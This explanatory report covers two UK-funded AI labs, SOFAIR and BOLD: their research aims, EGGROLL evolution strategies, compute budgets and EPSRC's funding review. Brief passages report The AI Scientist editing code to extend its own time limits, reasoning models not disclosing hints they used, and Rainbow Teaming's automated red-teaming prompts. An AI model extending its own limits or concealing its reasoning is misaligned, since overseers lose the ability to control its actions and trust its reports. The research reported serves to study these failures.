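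A new architecture may not fix hallucination, either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, attributes much of the problem to how AI tests are marked. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right one time in 365, which scores better than admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. If this is the main cause, changing the marking would help more than changing the architecture. SOFAIR's plan includes training schemes, so the lab could work on either, but Barber's public case is mostly about architecture.

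### Reasoning, and what the brain can teach

A transformer puts each token through the same layers however hard the question is, so it can only do more computation by generating more tokens. Companies have trained models to do this with great success, so it is hard to argue in late 2026 that transformers cannot reason. The remaining complaint is mainly about the time and computation this takes. If a home computer produces 25 tokens a second, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning takes nearly seven minutes.

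A model could instead process a problem repeatedly in its own layers before it writes anything. SOFAIR may try something like this, since the University of Oxford describes architectures inspired partly by how the human brain "integrates different kinds of thinking". Oxford does not specify which kinds, but quick recognition and slow deliberation are obvious candidates.

Wang, Li and colleagues at the start-up Sapient Intelligence have already tried that pair in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Citing the brain as their inspiration, they built a tiny model of 27 million parameters, with a slow part for planning and a fast part for detail. It solved about 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an early version of the reasoning test mentioned above. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), an analysis by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that the two-speed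 design made little difference compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Most of the gain came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung went further in *Less is More* (2025), replacing the two parts with one network of 7 million parameters, and reached 45%. These models can solve only the kinds of puzzles they were trained on and cannot hold a conversation. Still, they support SOFAIR's hope that an unusual design can do a lot with very little hardware. They also show that researchers need to remove a brain-like part and check whether the model gets worse before concluding that the part helps. Both models came from companies, so unusual architectures are not quite the neglected field that EPSRC had in mind.

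### Explaining an answer

If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the reason is spread across billions of unlabelled numbers. The bank can ask the model for an explanation, but it may be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time.

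Researchers can also study the calculations directly, as Barbero, Bronstein and colleagues did in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). Language models direct a surprising amount of their attention to the first token of a text, which usually carries no useful information. The paper's explanation is that the weights in each attention step must add up to one, so attention has to go somewhere even when a step has nothing useful to add. Directing it to the first token leaves the other tokens unchanged, which keeps the information in different words from blending together as it passes through the layers.

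That explains one odd behaviour, which is far from explaining a loan decision. But it is useful to anyone designing a replacement for attention, because the new design would need another way to do nothing. Researchers have also linked this behaviour to difficulties in compressing models, so a better design might also help SOFAIR with its hardware aim.

### The testbed model

SOFAIR is developing what the University of Oxford calls "an open-source multimodal frontier foundation model" to use as an in-house testbed for its ideas. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. A team with a new form of attention could replace that one component, leave everything else the same and see whether the model improved. Sharing one model would also let a statistician in Cambridge and a language researcher in Edinburgh compare their results.

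"Frontier" is an ambitious word given the computing time on offer. Meta reported that training its 2024 Llama 3.1 models took 1.46 million GPU hours for the smallest, which has 8 billion parameters, and 30.84 million for the largest, which has 405 billion. If SOFAIR gets the 3 million GPU hours that EPSRC originally attached to the first grant, it could train the smallest model twice in 18 months, with almost nothing left for other work. The largest model, which is no longer near the frontier, would need more than twice the 12 million hours that the call offered over six years.

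A modest testbed is feasible, though. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Gal and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, a small fraction of what Meta used. One such run takes about 16,000 H100 hours by the usual rule of thumb, so 3 million hours would be enough for nearly 190 runs, which would allow a serious programme of comparisons.

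The same paper gives a safety reason for training from scratch. A lab cannot take back an open model after releasing it, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues therefore filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A group that starts from a downloaded model cannot filter the data it was originally trained on. SOFAIR will be able to filter its training data, but UKRI and Oxford did not mention any plan to do so in their announcements.

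### What an ordinary computer can run

Memory is the main obstacle to running AI on the "widely available hardware" that UKRI promised, because a computer has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory while running it.

Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes, so 8 billion parameters take up 16 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to 4 GB.

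| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

A typical new laptop has about 16 GB of memory, which the model must share with the operating system and the browser. The 8-billion-parameter model therefore doesn't fit at 16 bits but fits comfortably at 4. Rounding from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16, but a model of this size usually loses only a little accuracy.

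Compression also makes the model faster. The computer has to read every parameter from memory to produce each token. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most 25 tokens a second with the 4 GB version, and about six with the 16 GB version.

The model also needs working memory for the conversation. With the design of Llama 3.1's smallest model, 8,000 tokens take about 1 GB, which is fine, but 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, take about 17 GB, four times the size of the compressed model. A new architecture could reduce this a lot. Some existing alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, keep a fixed-size summary however long the text gets, but they are worse at recalling exact details from far back.

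To improve on the free models that already run on laptops, SOFAIR has to get better answers out of the same few gigabytes.

### Why training costs so much more

Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. The number of tokens differs much more. An answer might take 1,000, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Training the 8-billion-parameter version therefore took as much arithmetic as generating 45 billion answers.

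At March 2026 rental prices, Meta's 1.46 million GPU hours would cost about £2.6 million. A home graphics card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would take more than 450 years to do the same work. The card also wouldn't have enough memory, since standard training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter to keep track of the adjustments, which comes to 128 GB for this model.

A developer pays to train a model once, but the cost of running it grows with every user. SOFAIR's models could move the running cost from a data centre to the user's own electricity bill. *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, a summary from SES, a consortium that includes UCL, Oxford and Cambridge, also describes the aim of making AI "more affordable to develop". Cutting development costs is harder, but it would do more for Britain's independence, because a country that can run models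 but can't afford to train them still relies on whoever releases them.

SOFAIR's interest in distributed systems may be relevant here. During training, chips normally share their adjustments to the model after every step. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that can mean sending 16 GB each time, which would take more than two minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection. Companies avoid this delay by connecting thousands of chips with very fast links in one building. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, without losing quality. If such methods work well for larger models, the four universities could pool computers in different cities.

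### Recruitment and first results

SOFAIR has begun to recruit doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The University of Oxford describes fully funded four-year studentships at the UCL AI Centre in London, with an enhanced stipend and extended visits to the partner universities. Ten students spread evenly would be two or three per university, so it makes sense to put them in one building, but a student with a supervisor in Edinburgh will mostly meet that supervisor by video.

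UKRI referred to both labs' "strong links with industry partners", but it named no company working with SOFAIR, and neither did Oxford or Edinburgh. Laptop and phone makers would be natural partners because they would benefit if good AI ran on their devices instead of in data centres.

SOFAIR does not appear to have released a model or published any results of its own by early December 2026. This is unsurprising, since less than six months have passed since the announcement and many of its researchers can barely have started. Once papers appear, it will be hard to tell which results the new grant made possible, because the lab's senior members already publish a great deal with other funding.

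## The BOLD Lab, led by the University of Oxford

At BOLD, Jakob Foerster wants to change how AI models learn, whereas David Barber's case for SOFAIR rests mostly on how they are designed. Nearly all of today's models learn by backpropagation, a method that traces each mistake back through the model to work out which numbers to adjust. One of BOLD's three research programmes looks for alternatives to it. The other two are about AI that works with people and about robots that learn from little data.

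### Five groups in one lab

BOLD merges five existing research groups:

| Group | University | Head | Main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Oxford | Jakob Foerster | Learning among several AI agents |
| WhiRL | Oxford | Shimon Whiteson | Learning from rewards |
| DARK | UCL | Tim Rocktäschel | Open-ended learning |
| LASP | UCL | Laura Toni | Machine learning and signal processing |
| AIRL | Imperial | Antoine Cully | Robots that adapt |

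Ani Calinescu, an Oxford computer scientist, is also one of the lab's leaders. Calinescu and Foerster had already worked together on a simulator of a stock exchange's order book, which may be one reason trading firms are interested in the lab.

In the usual consortium, each university takes a share of the grant, hires its own staff and works on its own part of the plan. The groups meet a few times a year and write a joint report for the funder. If BOLD divided its initial research grant this way, each of the five groups could hire six or seven people, at a full cost of £150,000 per person per year, and no group could attempt a very large project.

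The University of Oxford describes a different arrangement, in which the academic leads combine their labs and run them as "one focussed entity". The merged lab has more than 80 researchers. Samson Donick, a doctoral student who played a leading role in finding industry support, described a plan to test many early ideas quickly and scale up the most promising. A lab run this way can assign 20 people and most of its computing time to one idea, as a company would.

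It also has to stop work on the other ideas, which is harder in a university. BOLD offers its senior researchers full academic freedom, so a director who wants to end a project may have to persuade the person running it. The staff still have three different employers, and a young researcher's next job may depend more on first-author papers than on a large joint project. The merger will achieve little unless the groups share computing time and credit researchers for working on each other's ideas.

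### How backpropagation works

Consider a network with only two weights, another name for parameters. It multiplies its input by the first weight, then multiplies the result by the second. With an input of 2 and weights of 3 and 0.5, the intermediate result is 6 and the output is 3. If the right answer was 4, one step of training goes like this:

1. Measure the error. Squaring the difference between 3 and 4 gives a loss of 1.
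2. Find how the loss changes with the output. The slope is 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, so a slightly larger output would reduce the loss.
3. Find the slope for the second weight. This weight multiplied the intermediate result of 6, so its slope is −2 × 6 = −12.
4. Go back one more layer. The slope for the intermediate result is −2 × 0.5 = −1. The first weight multiplied the input of 2, so its slope is −1 × 2 = −2.
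5. Move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 3.02 and 0.62, and the output rises to about 3.74.

The slopes together make up the gradient. One backward pass gives the slope for every weight in the network, and it takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass that produced the answer. That efficiency is the main reason backpropagation has been so hard to replace.

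Step 3 needed the number 6 from the forward pass, so the computer had to keep it in memory. A large model produces thousands of such intermediate results for every token in every layer, and the computer has to keep them until the backward pass uses them. For a transformer with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, a common rule of thumb gives about 4.5 MB per token, or 36 GB for 8,000 tokens. Standard training also needs about 128 GB for the parameters and their adjustments. When the same model only answers questions, the computer can discard most intermediate results almost immediately.

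Developers can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, but recalculating all of them adds about a third to the arithmetic. Backpropagation also requires every operation to have a useful slope. Rounding to a whole number doesn't have one, because a small change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged.

### Evolution strategies

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in the mid-1960s. The method trains a model without a backward pass by making many copies of it, changing each copy's weights slightly at random, scoring the copies on a task, and moving the original's weights towards the changes that scored well.

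In the two-weight example, a copy with both weights raised by 0.1 outputs 3.72, and a copy with both lowered by 0.1 outputs 2.32. The first is closer to 4, so the original should move that way. For N copies, the rule is

M ← M + (α/N) Σ Eᵢ fᵢ

where M is the table of weights, Eᵢ is the random change to copy i, fᵢ is that copy's score, and α is the step size. The computer never needs a slope, so it can train models that use rounding or call an ordinary program such as a calculator.

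But each copy contributes only one score, whereas backpropagation finds a slope for every weight. A model with billions of weights therefore needs a great many copies, and giving each its own full set of random changes would take far too much memory.

Foerster's and Whiteson's groups found a way round this before BOLD existed. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each table of changes from two thin strips of random numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a full set of changes has nearly 17 million numbers. In its simplest form, EGGROLL fills the table by multiplying a column of 4,096 numbers by a row of 4,096, which takes 8,192 numbers, about 2,000 times fewer.

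The copies can also share most of the computation. For each copy, the computer must calculate (M + σabᵀ)x, where x is the input, a and b are the strips, and σ sets the size of the change. This equals Mx + σa(bᵀx). A graphics chip can calculate the large Mx term for many copies together very efficiently, and each copy's correction takes little extra computation. Sarkar and colleagues report that this made training with large populations over a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies for models with a billion parameters. Training ran at up to 91% of the speed of simply using the model.

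EGGROLL could also suit the decentralised training that BOLD wants to explore. Each machine can regenerate every copy's random changes from an agreed starting number, so the machines only need to exchange scores. A million scores take up about 4 MB, while machines training an 8-billion-parameter model with backpropagation may have to send 16 GB at each step.

### What EGGROLL has achieved

These are some of the main results that Sarkar and colleagues report:

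| Test | With EGGROLL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model from scratch, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 3.40 | 3.58 for a transformer using backpropagation |
| Number puzzles, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 35% | 23% with GRPO |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, 14-billion-parameter model | 30% | 13% before training |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, same model | 33% | 7% before training |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics, same model | 13% | 11% before training |

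The small model learned to predict text one character at a time using only 8-bit whole numbers, which would make ordinary backpropagation very difficult. Trained with 1,048,576 copies, it beat a transformer of the same depth and width that saw the same amount of data per step. Earlier work on evolution strategies had used at most 1,440 copies.

However, this run took about 180 times as many GPU hours as the transformer's. The transformer was also trained with a basic form of gradient descent rather than the more effective methods developers normally use. Both scores are poor by modern standards, since good language models need about 1 bit per byte or less. The experiment shows that training from scratch without gradients is possible, but it does not yet support BOLD's hope of using less computing power. The method could still be useful where data is scarce and computing power is plentiful.

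The results for further training existing models are more practical. GRPO is a popular method that samples several answers to a question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. Both methods had the same GPU and the same amount of time on the number puzzles, but EGGROLL needed so little memory that it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. With this extra capacity, it scored 12 percentage points higher.

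GRPO needed too much memory to train the 14-billion-parameter model on the available hardware. EGGROLL trained the model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, which would have cost about £680 at March 2026 rental prices. The gains on the two AIME competitions are large, though each has only 30 questions, and the gain on HMMT is small enough that it could be due to chance.

These tests used RWKV-7, which helped EGGROLL because the model's fixed-size working memory, like Mamba's, leaves more room for copies. On Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, EGGROLL only roughly matched GRPO.

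There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that evolution strategies can replace backpropagation everywhere. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if the random changes shrink faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient. The method then improves the model for the same reason that backpropagation does. But backpropagation calculates that gradient exactly, so where it works and fits in memory, evolution strategies only provide a noisy estimate of the same quantity.

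In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) found that for one table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, even a million random directions would leave an average squared error about 16 times the squared size of the gradient. Almost all of this noise comes from evolution strategies in general, and EGGROLL's thin strips add only 0.098% to it. Training can still work because the errors partly cancel over many small steps.

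They also constructed a mathematical function on which EGGROLL's simplest form moves away from the best answer. This seems unlikely to matter much in practice, since the problem disappears for simple bowl-shaped functions and shrinks quickly as the random changes get smaller. More usefully, they halved the number of tests per random direction. EGGROLL normally tries each change forwards and backwards, while their version tries it once and compares the score with the average of the other copies. In 14 comparisons on models of up to 14 billion parameters, with equal running time, their version was significantly better in 11 and never significantly worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, the gain for an 8-billion-parameter model was 14.1 percentage points. EGGROLL can probably be improved further, since two outsiders improved it this much within a year.

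Forgetting is a more serious worry for a lab that wants adaptable AI. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) links the method to the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. For example, a model might get better at algebra and worse at following instructions. Other researchers are already working on the problem. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that the method gives broader coverage of reasoning problems than GRPO.

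On this evidence, evolution strategies are a good way to adapt a model that is too large to train normally on the available chips, and a promising way to train models that have no usable gradient. Using them to build a language model from scratch still takes a very large amount of compute. BOLD's plan does not commit it to evolution strategies, so it may also pursue other alternatives.

### AI that works with people

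BOLD's second programme, human-centric learning and discovery, is about training AI systems to work well with people. Foerster has worked on this problem for years, and a simple game shows why it is difficult.

Two players who can't talk to each other must each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, they win the points it is worth. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two AI agents that practise together will probably settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But either agent would match a stranger only by luck, because the stranger may have settled on a different lever. If each picks one of the nine at random, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Sensible strangers would both choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and win 0.9.

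Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster used this example in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). They shuffled equivalent choices during training so that agents could not rely on arbitrary habits. In a small preliminary test with people on the card game Hanabi, these agents scored better than agents that had only practised with themselves. Most work, unlike a card game, has no fixed rules or score. An AI assistant in a hospital, for example, would have to learn what a particular nurse needs without being scored after each shift.

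BOLD wants to apply this kind of research to "co-scientists", AI systems that help researchers come up with ideas and test them. Foerster also co-wrote *The AI Scientist* (2024), which described a system that proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted a paper, all for less than $15. The system sometimes made serious errors in interpreting its results. When experiments ran over their time limit, it sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

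That system was meant to work alone. A co-scientist works with a person who has knowledge it lacks and can carry out only some of its suggestions. A chemist with enough money for two experiments gets little help from 200 plausible ideas. The co-scientist should find the two experiments that would teach the chemist most, and explain them well enough for the chemist to spot a mistake.

This is probably the least neglected of BOLD's three subjects. Google announced an AI co-scientist in February 2025, and the large AI companies have obvious reasons to automate research. BOLD's best chance of contributing may be its emphasis on the person working with the AI, since companies can more easily measure how much an AI system does by itself than how much it improves a person's work. The lab does not appear to have published a co-scientist experiment yet.

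### Open-ended learning

The "open-ended learning" in the lab's name refers to attempts to let AI systems find their own training data. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette describe this as a change from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from". They argue that large models have made it easier to learn from a given dataset, so getting the right data is now the harder problem.

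A robot being trained to find its way through mazes may master the 1,000 mazes its programmer supplies and then stop improving. An open-ended system has a second part that keeps inventing mazes. It should not choose them at random, because most would be too easy or impossible.

One common rule is to choose mazes with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the score the robot gets. Regret is zero for a maze the robot already solves perfectly, and also for an impossible maze, since no robot could do better. The rule therefore favours mazes that the robot could solve but doesn't yet, and these get harder as it improves. The best possible score is usually unknown, so the system has to estimate it, which is manageable for a maze but much harder for a task such as "design a better battery".

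A co-scientist faces the same choice when it decides which experiment to suggest next, so progress on one programme could help the other.

### Robots that adapt with little data

Training data is harder to collect for robots than for language models, because each new example takes time and may break something. A simulated robot can fall over a million times in an afternoon, but a real one has to get up or be picked up after each fall.

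Antoine Cully's best-known work combines the two. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret used a two-stage method to enable a six-legged robot to learn to walk again after it was damaged.

In the first, a computer simulates the undamaged robot and looks for many different ways of walking, instead of just the fastest. It sorts them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, there are 15,625 possible types of gait, and the computer keeps the fastest example it finds of each. After about two weeks, one computer had built a map of around 13,000 gaits. Some hardly use one of the legs, which makes them very useful if that leg breaks.

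The second stage happens on the damaged robot and requires no diagnosis of the damage. The robot tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest and measures its real speed. If the gait fails, the robot also lowers the predicted speeds of similar gaits, then tries the most promising one left. It stops when it finds a gait whose measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any other.

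The robot adapted to five kinds of damage, including missing legs, in less than two minutes. The researchers also tested the method on a robot arm with joints broken in 14 different ways. But the robot could only choose from gaits it already had, so damage that ruined all of them would leave it unable to adapt. The adaptation time also excludes two weeks of preparation, and walking quickly across a floor is much simpler than tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

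More recent work by other researchers shows roughly what BOLD has to beat. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.85 metres a second in 25 minutes of training on the real machine, with 15 falls. The whole process took much longer, because people had to reset the robot after falls and turn it round at the edge of the training area. The learning ran on a laptop connected by cable, which is not quite the "onboard computing power" that BOLD has in mind.

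In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot learned to walk in simulation, then used about 30 minutes of real data per task to correct its model of the world. Before the correction, it failed every trial with a 15 kg load and every trial on an oily plastic sheet. Afterwards, it succeeded in four of the five trials with the load and all five on the oil. With only five trials, a robot with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in all of them about one time in 20.

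Cully's two minutes and the others' half an hour are not directly comparable, because choosing from a prepared list is easier than changing what a neural network has learned. A combined method might first find a gait that keeps the robot upright, then improve it with real data.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024), by Rocktäschel, Foerster and others, applied the same kind of map as Cully's to chatbot safety, with harmful prompts in place of gaits. The method sorts prompts by type of harm and style of attack, and keeps the most effective one for each combination. It found hundreds of effective prompts, with success rates above 90% on every model tested, and developers can train a model to resist these prompts. This is a good argument for putting robotics and language-model groups in the same lab.

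### Fellows and students

In its first phase, BOLD plans to recruit up to 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students across the three universities. It advertised the fellowships with salaries from £65,336 and an application deadline of 15 September 2026. Fellows choose their own research, help run the lab and supervise students.

The advertisements differ on how senior applicants should be. In the formal job description, the University of Oxford asks for "a recognised authority in their field" who is already responsible for a programme of independently funded projects, but the notice on ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, encourages people about to finish a doctorate to apply.

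The posts last 12 months, presumably because most of BOLD's funding is not yet certain. This is a weakness for a lab that wants risky ideas. A fellow who spends three months settling in and three looking for the next job has six left for research, which encourages safe projects that quickly produce a paper. BOLD says it is exploring extensions, and it also welcomes academics on sabbatical, who would have a job to go back to.

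BOLD plans to take 18 students, who would cost about £1.95 million over four years at the minimum stipend and fees. EPSRC's call capped the training grant at £1.9 million, and Oxford puts the money for students at £2 million. Either amount would leave little or nothing for travel, equipment or a higher stipend, so BOLD needs companies to pay for some of the places.

### Computing and company support

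BOLD has 3 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for its first 18 months, enough to run about 228 GPUs continuously. It aims for 5,000 H100-equivalent chips, about 22 times as many. Some of that compute might come from public machines, but BOLD is also relying on industry.

The lab held a launch festival in Oxford in the summer of 2026, with more than 350 people and a mixture of talks and working sessions. University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* names many companies, but their commitments vary a lot:

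| Company | What it has offered |
|---|---|
| Iconic and Lendable | Money for doctoral students, amount not published |
| Nvidia | Past grants, computing and engineering help for the groups; hopes to continue |
| AMD | A memorandum to explore up to £5 million of computing |
| Nscale and Era4 | Named as collaborators, with no contribution specified |
| Hudson River Trading | A speaker and a public endorsement |
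| XTX Markets | A speaker; a donor to the university, with no gift to BOLD specified |

The student places are the only support that is clearly new funding for BOLD. Iconic works on AI for entertainment and Lendable is an online lender, so neither is a frontier lab. This fits the earlier guess that smaller users of AI would have better reasons to pay for this research. Nvidia's help was mostly in the past and included a co-author on the EGGROLL paper.

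AMD's offer is the largest with a stated figure, but it is easy to misread as a firm commitment. Oxford wrote that AMD "will provide" computing for BOLD's researchers. In its own announcement on 12 August, AMD (2026) wrote more cautiously that it "would explore providing" up to £5 million of computing over 18 months. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two organisations hope to do without obliging either to do it.

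At March 2026 prices, the full £5 million would pay for about 216 H100s running continuously for 18 months. That would nearly double the number of chips BOLD has, but the total would be about 9% of its target of 5,000. AMD's chips might give somewhat better value, although BOLD's researchers would have to spend time adapting software that many of them wrote for Nvidia's.

### What BOLD has released

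BOLD has promised to publish its training software, model weights, benchmarks, and the data and software for its evaluations, which is more than many academic groups share. The training software is particularly valuable because others can make little use of a new learning method if they have only the finished model.

The BOLD Lab does not appear to have released anything under its own name as of early December 2026. The EGGROLL code is public, but Sarkar and colleagues released it in November 2025, months before the competition opened. They ran some of the work on Isambard-AI, using computing time from earlier projects.

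## The review that decides the rest of the money

EPSRC planned to assess both labs in the autumn of 2026, before either could have produced much research. Each lab must pass this assessment, called a stage-gate review, before EPSRC releases about £22 million more to it. As of early December 2026, EPSRC does not appear to have announced a result for either lab.

### How EPSRC designed the review

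UKRI set out the steps in the call, when EPSRC still expected to fund one lab from 1 May 2026. About six months after the start, the lab would submit a detailed application for a five-year research grant covering all aspects of the lab. An expert panel would probably interview the team, as in the first round. EPSRC aimed to confirm the result by the start of February 2027 so that the new grant could begin on 1 May.

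| | May–Oct 2026 | Nov 2026–Apr 2027 | May–Oct 2027 | Nov 2027–Apr 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial research grant | Runs | Runs | Runs | |
| Review | Lab prepares | Lab applies, EPSRC decides | | |
| Second research grant | | | Runs, after a pass | Runs, after a pass |
| Training grant | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

A lab that passed the review would hold both research grants for six months in 2027. The overlap gives a lab that recruited slowly time to finish spending its initial grant, and a slightly late decision would not leave anyone unpaid. But it also makes the funding uneven. If a lab spent each grant at a steady rate, it would have about £2 million from EPSRC for research in the six months before the overlap, £4.2 million during it and £2.2 million in the six months after. A lab that hired enough people to spend the full £4.2 million would soon have to let many of them go.

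The review comes early because the initial grant lasts only 18 months. In UKRI's published equality assessment, EPSRC said it wanted fixed-term staff to know at least six months before the grant ended whether their funding would continue, which means deciding within a year. EPSRC planned to decide after nine months. It could have waited another three for more evidence and still given staff six months' notice, though the overlap would have been shorter.

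The panel will therefore judge plans and preparations more than science. Recruitment at BOLD shows how little time there was. Applications for its 12 fellowships closed on 15 September. The job advertisement, University of Oxford's *BOLD Fellow* (2026), makes the fellows responsible for developing the lab's "strategic and scientific direction", but on the call's timetable they would have arrived just as the lab finished its proposal for the next five years.

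### Why EPSRC split the award

EPSRC split the award so it could choose a winner from a simpler application and leave the detailed checks on partnerships, responsible research and equality for the review.

This was a reasonable way to start quickly without committing all the money. If a lab turned out to be badly run, EPSRC could lose the initial grants but not the £22 million. It would learn much less about the quality of the research than about how the lab was run, since six months is too short to find out whether a new way of training AI works.

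One advantage of examining responsible research later is that by the review SOFAIR should know roughly what kind of model it plans to release, whereas in March a bidder could describe possible harms only in general terms. The panel could ask how the lab would test that model for dangerous abilities, and what result would persuade it not to release the model. EPSRC has more influence over the answer before it awards the second grant than afterwards.

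EPSRC also said that equality would be "a key part" of the review. By then, a panel could ask who had applied for the lab's first jobs and who had got them. EPSRC set February 2027 as the date to revisit its own equality assessment because it planned to do so as part of the same review.

### What each lab has to bring

The biggest change from March is that outside partners are expected rather than forbidden. If EPSRC asks for the usual signed letters, BOLD will need a firmer commitment from AMD than its plan to "explore" providing computing time. SOFAIR has not publicly named any companies, but David Barber's existing research hub works with several, so SOFAIR may just have said less about them.

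Either lab could also widen its geographic coverage by partnering with a university or company in another part of the UK.

EPSRC has not published a minimum that partners must contribute by the review. Extra money from the host university didn't help in the first round and probably won't in the review, so a panel could give SOFAIR credit for £1 million from a laptop maker but not for the same amount from UCL.

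The University of Oxford has set a demanding standard for BOLD by saying it wants to "multiply" the government's investment through industry. Even doubling £30 million would take another £30 million from industry, six times the most that AMD has discussed.

Each lab must also work towards sustaining itself by the end of the award. If EPSRC's £22 million for the second research grant covers the usual 80% of the full cost, that cost will be £27.5 million, or £5.5 million a year. The lab would need about that much every year from other sources to stay the same size after 2032. Companies and donors might provide some of it, but selling the research will be difficult if most of it is open source. A plan for 2032 written in 2026 will be largely guesswork, so signed commitments for the next year or two would probably be better evidence for the panel.

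During the first six months, each lab also had to work with EPSRC on a logic model and a theory of change. A logic model sets out the steps from funding to benefits. SOFAIR's might start with money for researchers, who design a new architecture and use it to build a model that runs on a laptop. Small firms would then use the model and spend less on cloud services. The theory of change explains why each step should lead to the next. The last step in this example is probably the hardest to defend, because small firms can already download free models from large companies.

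### What happens if a lab fails

A lab that failed the review would keep its initial research grant until the planned end date. Under the original dates, staff would have almost nine months' notice, three more than EPSRC's minimum. The professors would still have their university jobs. BOLD's five research groups existed before the lab and could separate again. The lab would also have little expensive equipment to dispose of.

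People on short contracts are the most exposed. BOLD's fellows have 12-month posts, so passing the review wouldn't guarantee them a second year, but failing it would leave the lab with much less money to keep them. Some may not have realised the risk when they applied. The recruitment notice on ELLIS described BOLD's funding as "up to £30M over six years" without mentioning the review, although the university's own advertisement was clearer.

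Doctoral students would keep their funding for the full four years under the separate training grant. But most of the postdoctoral researchers who help train them would probably leave when the research grant ended.

The students could lose computing time as well. EPSRC tied the GPU hours to the research grants, so if the lab failed the review, students would apparently have to apply for time on the national supercomputers like anyone else. For someone halfway through a thesis on new training methods, losing that time could be as damaging as losing colleagues.

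EPSRC could presumably give a weaker lab a smaller grant after the review, rather than nothing, because it offered "up to" a maximum sum.

### Has the timetable slipped?

In June, UKRI said it would release further funding after "an assessment in autumn 2026" to ensure that early progress and robust plans were in place. This roughly fits the call, under which a lab starting on 1 May would have applied for further funding around the beginning of November. But the grants could hardly have started on 1 May, since ministers did not announce the winners until 23 June.

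BOLD seems to have started about six weeks late. Two University of Oxford job advertisements from July, *Senior Programme Manager* (2026) and *PA and Project Administrator* (2026), are for posts that end on 14 December 2027. If the initial 18-month grant ends on the same day, it began on 15 June 2026. UCL does not appear to have published a start date for SOFAIR.

| Step | Date in the call | BOLD, if every step moved with its start |
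|---|---|---|
| Initial research grant starts | 1 May 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Lab applies for the second grant | About 1 November 2026 | Mid-December 2026 |
| EPSRC confirms the result | By early February 2027 | By mid-March 2027 |
| Second research grant starts | 1 May 2027 | 15 June 2027 |
| Initial research grant ends | 31 October 2027 | 14 December 2027 |

An application in mid-December would be rather late for an autumn assessment. EPSRC may have kept the original November date, which would have given BOLD only four and a half months to hire people, find partners and write the proposal. Or UKRI may have used "autumn" loosely. With the later end date, EPSRC could announce BOLD's result as late as mid-June 2027 and still give staff six months' notice.

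In early December, EPSRC would still have had about two months to decide even on the original timetable, so the lack of a result by then is not a sign of trouble.

### Can both labs pass?

EPSRC does not appear to have published criteria for reviewing two labs. It wrote the call for a single award and said it would send the winner further details of the review, so the labs may know much more than the public.

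The budget appears large enough for both labs to pass. The roughly £44 million left after the initial payments is twice the £22 million that BOLD could receive. If the labs were competing for one second-stage grant of that size, the total budget would be only £38 million. It is less clear what would happen to the money if one lab failed, but EPSRC might offer some of it to the other lab or spend it on something else.

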